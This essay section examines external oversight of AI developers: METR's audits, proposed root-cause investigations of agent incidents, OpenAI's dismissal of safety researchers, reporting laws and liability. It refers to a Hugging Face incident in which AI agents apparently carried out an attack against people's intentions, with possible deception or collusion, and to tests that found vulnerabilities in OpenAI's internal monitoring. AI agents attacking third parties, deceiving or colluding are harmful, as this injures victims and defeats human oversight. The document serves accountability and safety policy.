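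METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) offers some reason to trust METR as an outside auditor, because it disagrees with Anthropic. METR accepted that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which an auditor who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out.

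Deeper access also changes what an auditor can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report, under earlier terms that let the company veto publication. They could test the report's reasoning but had no separate access to the systems it described. By contrast, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

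Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside companies because tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo hopes to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its main example, the Hugging Face attack, supports the conclusion, since most of the agents involved ran an unreleased model.

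An auditor with deep access is another place secrets can leak from. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, thieves stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident.

### Finding the cause of an incident

In July 2026 METR proposed a standard procedure for incidents in which agents act against people's intentions. Companies would systematically record such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

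The investigators would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were running, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

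METR argues that investigators need to be able to:

- run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or recreate the conditions of the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training

For the most thorough investigations, METR also proposes that developers retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing narrower findings first.

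The August investigation of OpenAI's agents met only part of this standard, because its terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Even a full investigation would depend on the developer having kept the relevant transcripts and training data and handing them over. Staff interviews also depend on employees feeling free to answer.

### The dispute over talking to METR

That condition came into public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that the dismissals were over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, denying that they had mishandled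 sensitive information.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

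Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

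Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee might have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to disclose. Without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules permitted, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable policy or punished useful candour.

The researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, an evaluator could keep its desk and its access to documents but hear less from the people who know where the problems are. The company can reduce this risk by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on what employees may discuss, and by having someone other than the employees' managers settle disputes, though the evaluator then relies on that person's independence.

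### Legal duties to report

The law can make some disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gave large AI developers 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer whose own monitoring misses an incident has no duty to report it.

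According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), records of accidents and near misses in aviation and healthcare help investigators explain single cases and find patterns across many. Incident reporting on AI agents has relied largely on public information, which usually leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. A useful duty to report incidents would therefore have to cover those private records, and the authority receiving them would need people who can interpret them.

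Legislators can also ask questions after an incident. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given at a hearing on 30 September, METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. But much of what METR knew about the Hugging Face attack came from records that OpenAI had supplied.

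One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* proposed legally requiring companies to accept outside investigators after a severe enough incident, with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Investigators would then no longer need the company's goodwill, but they would still need intact records and a government willing to fund them without interfering.

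### Liability, reputation and several watchers

Defenders of institutions can reply that these dependencies don't show that institutions can't serve as the last layer. People board aircraft and keep money in banks without a final, infallible guardian. Companies take care because they would have to pay for harm and lose customers, and because many people with different interests are watching. On this view, institutions end the regress in practice once nobody has enough reason to add another check.

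The Hugging Face incident gives this reply some support. Hugging Face had its own records, and it disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions and had already contacted the FBI. A victim with independent evidence and a strong reason to look can be a better check than another reviewer inside the company responsible, though in this case the check worked only after the harm had occurred.

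Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a €10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It would prevent an average of €100 million of damage a year, so it is worth buying for €50 million. But a company with only €1 billion to lose would save an average of €10 million a year, so liability alone gives it no reason to spend the €50 million. If victims could prove the company's responsibility only half the time, the saving would fall to €5 million. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can pay and can judge the risk.

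Reputation works as a check only if people can learn which companies are careful. METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. This may have helped persuade rivals to take part, but it also made it harder for customers to identify and reward the safer ones.

Several watchers, like several monitors, need to draw on different evidence. Besides METR, Anthropic works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but all three could make the same mistake if the company gave them the same incomplete documents. Employees, customers and victims can also help because they may know things the company didn't show its auditors.

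The defenders are right that institutions can work without certainty, largely by learning from failures. But people can learn this way only from failures they notice, can trace to a cause and survive. The furniture buyer can recover from paying €18,000 to a stranger, and its insurer, auditor and next approver can learn from the loss. If a failure can't be undone, compensation and a damaged reputation come too late, and safety depends on what people checked beforehand.
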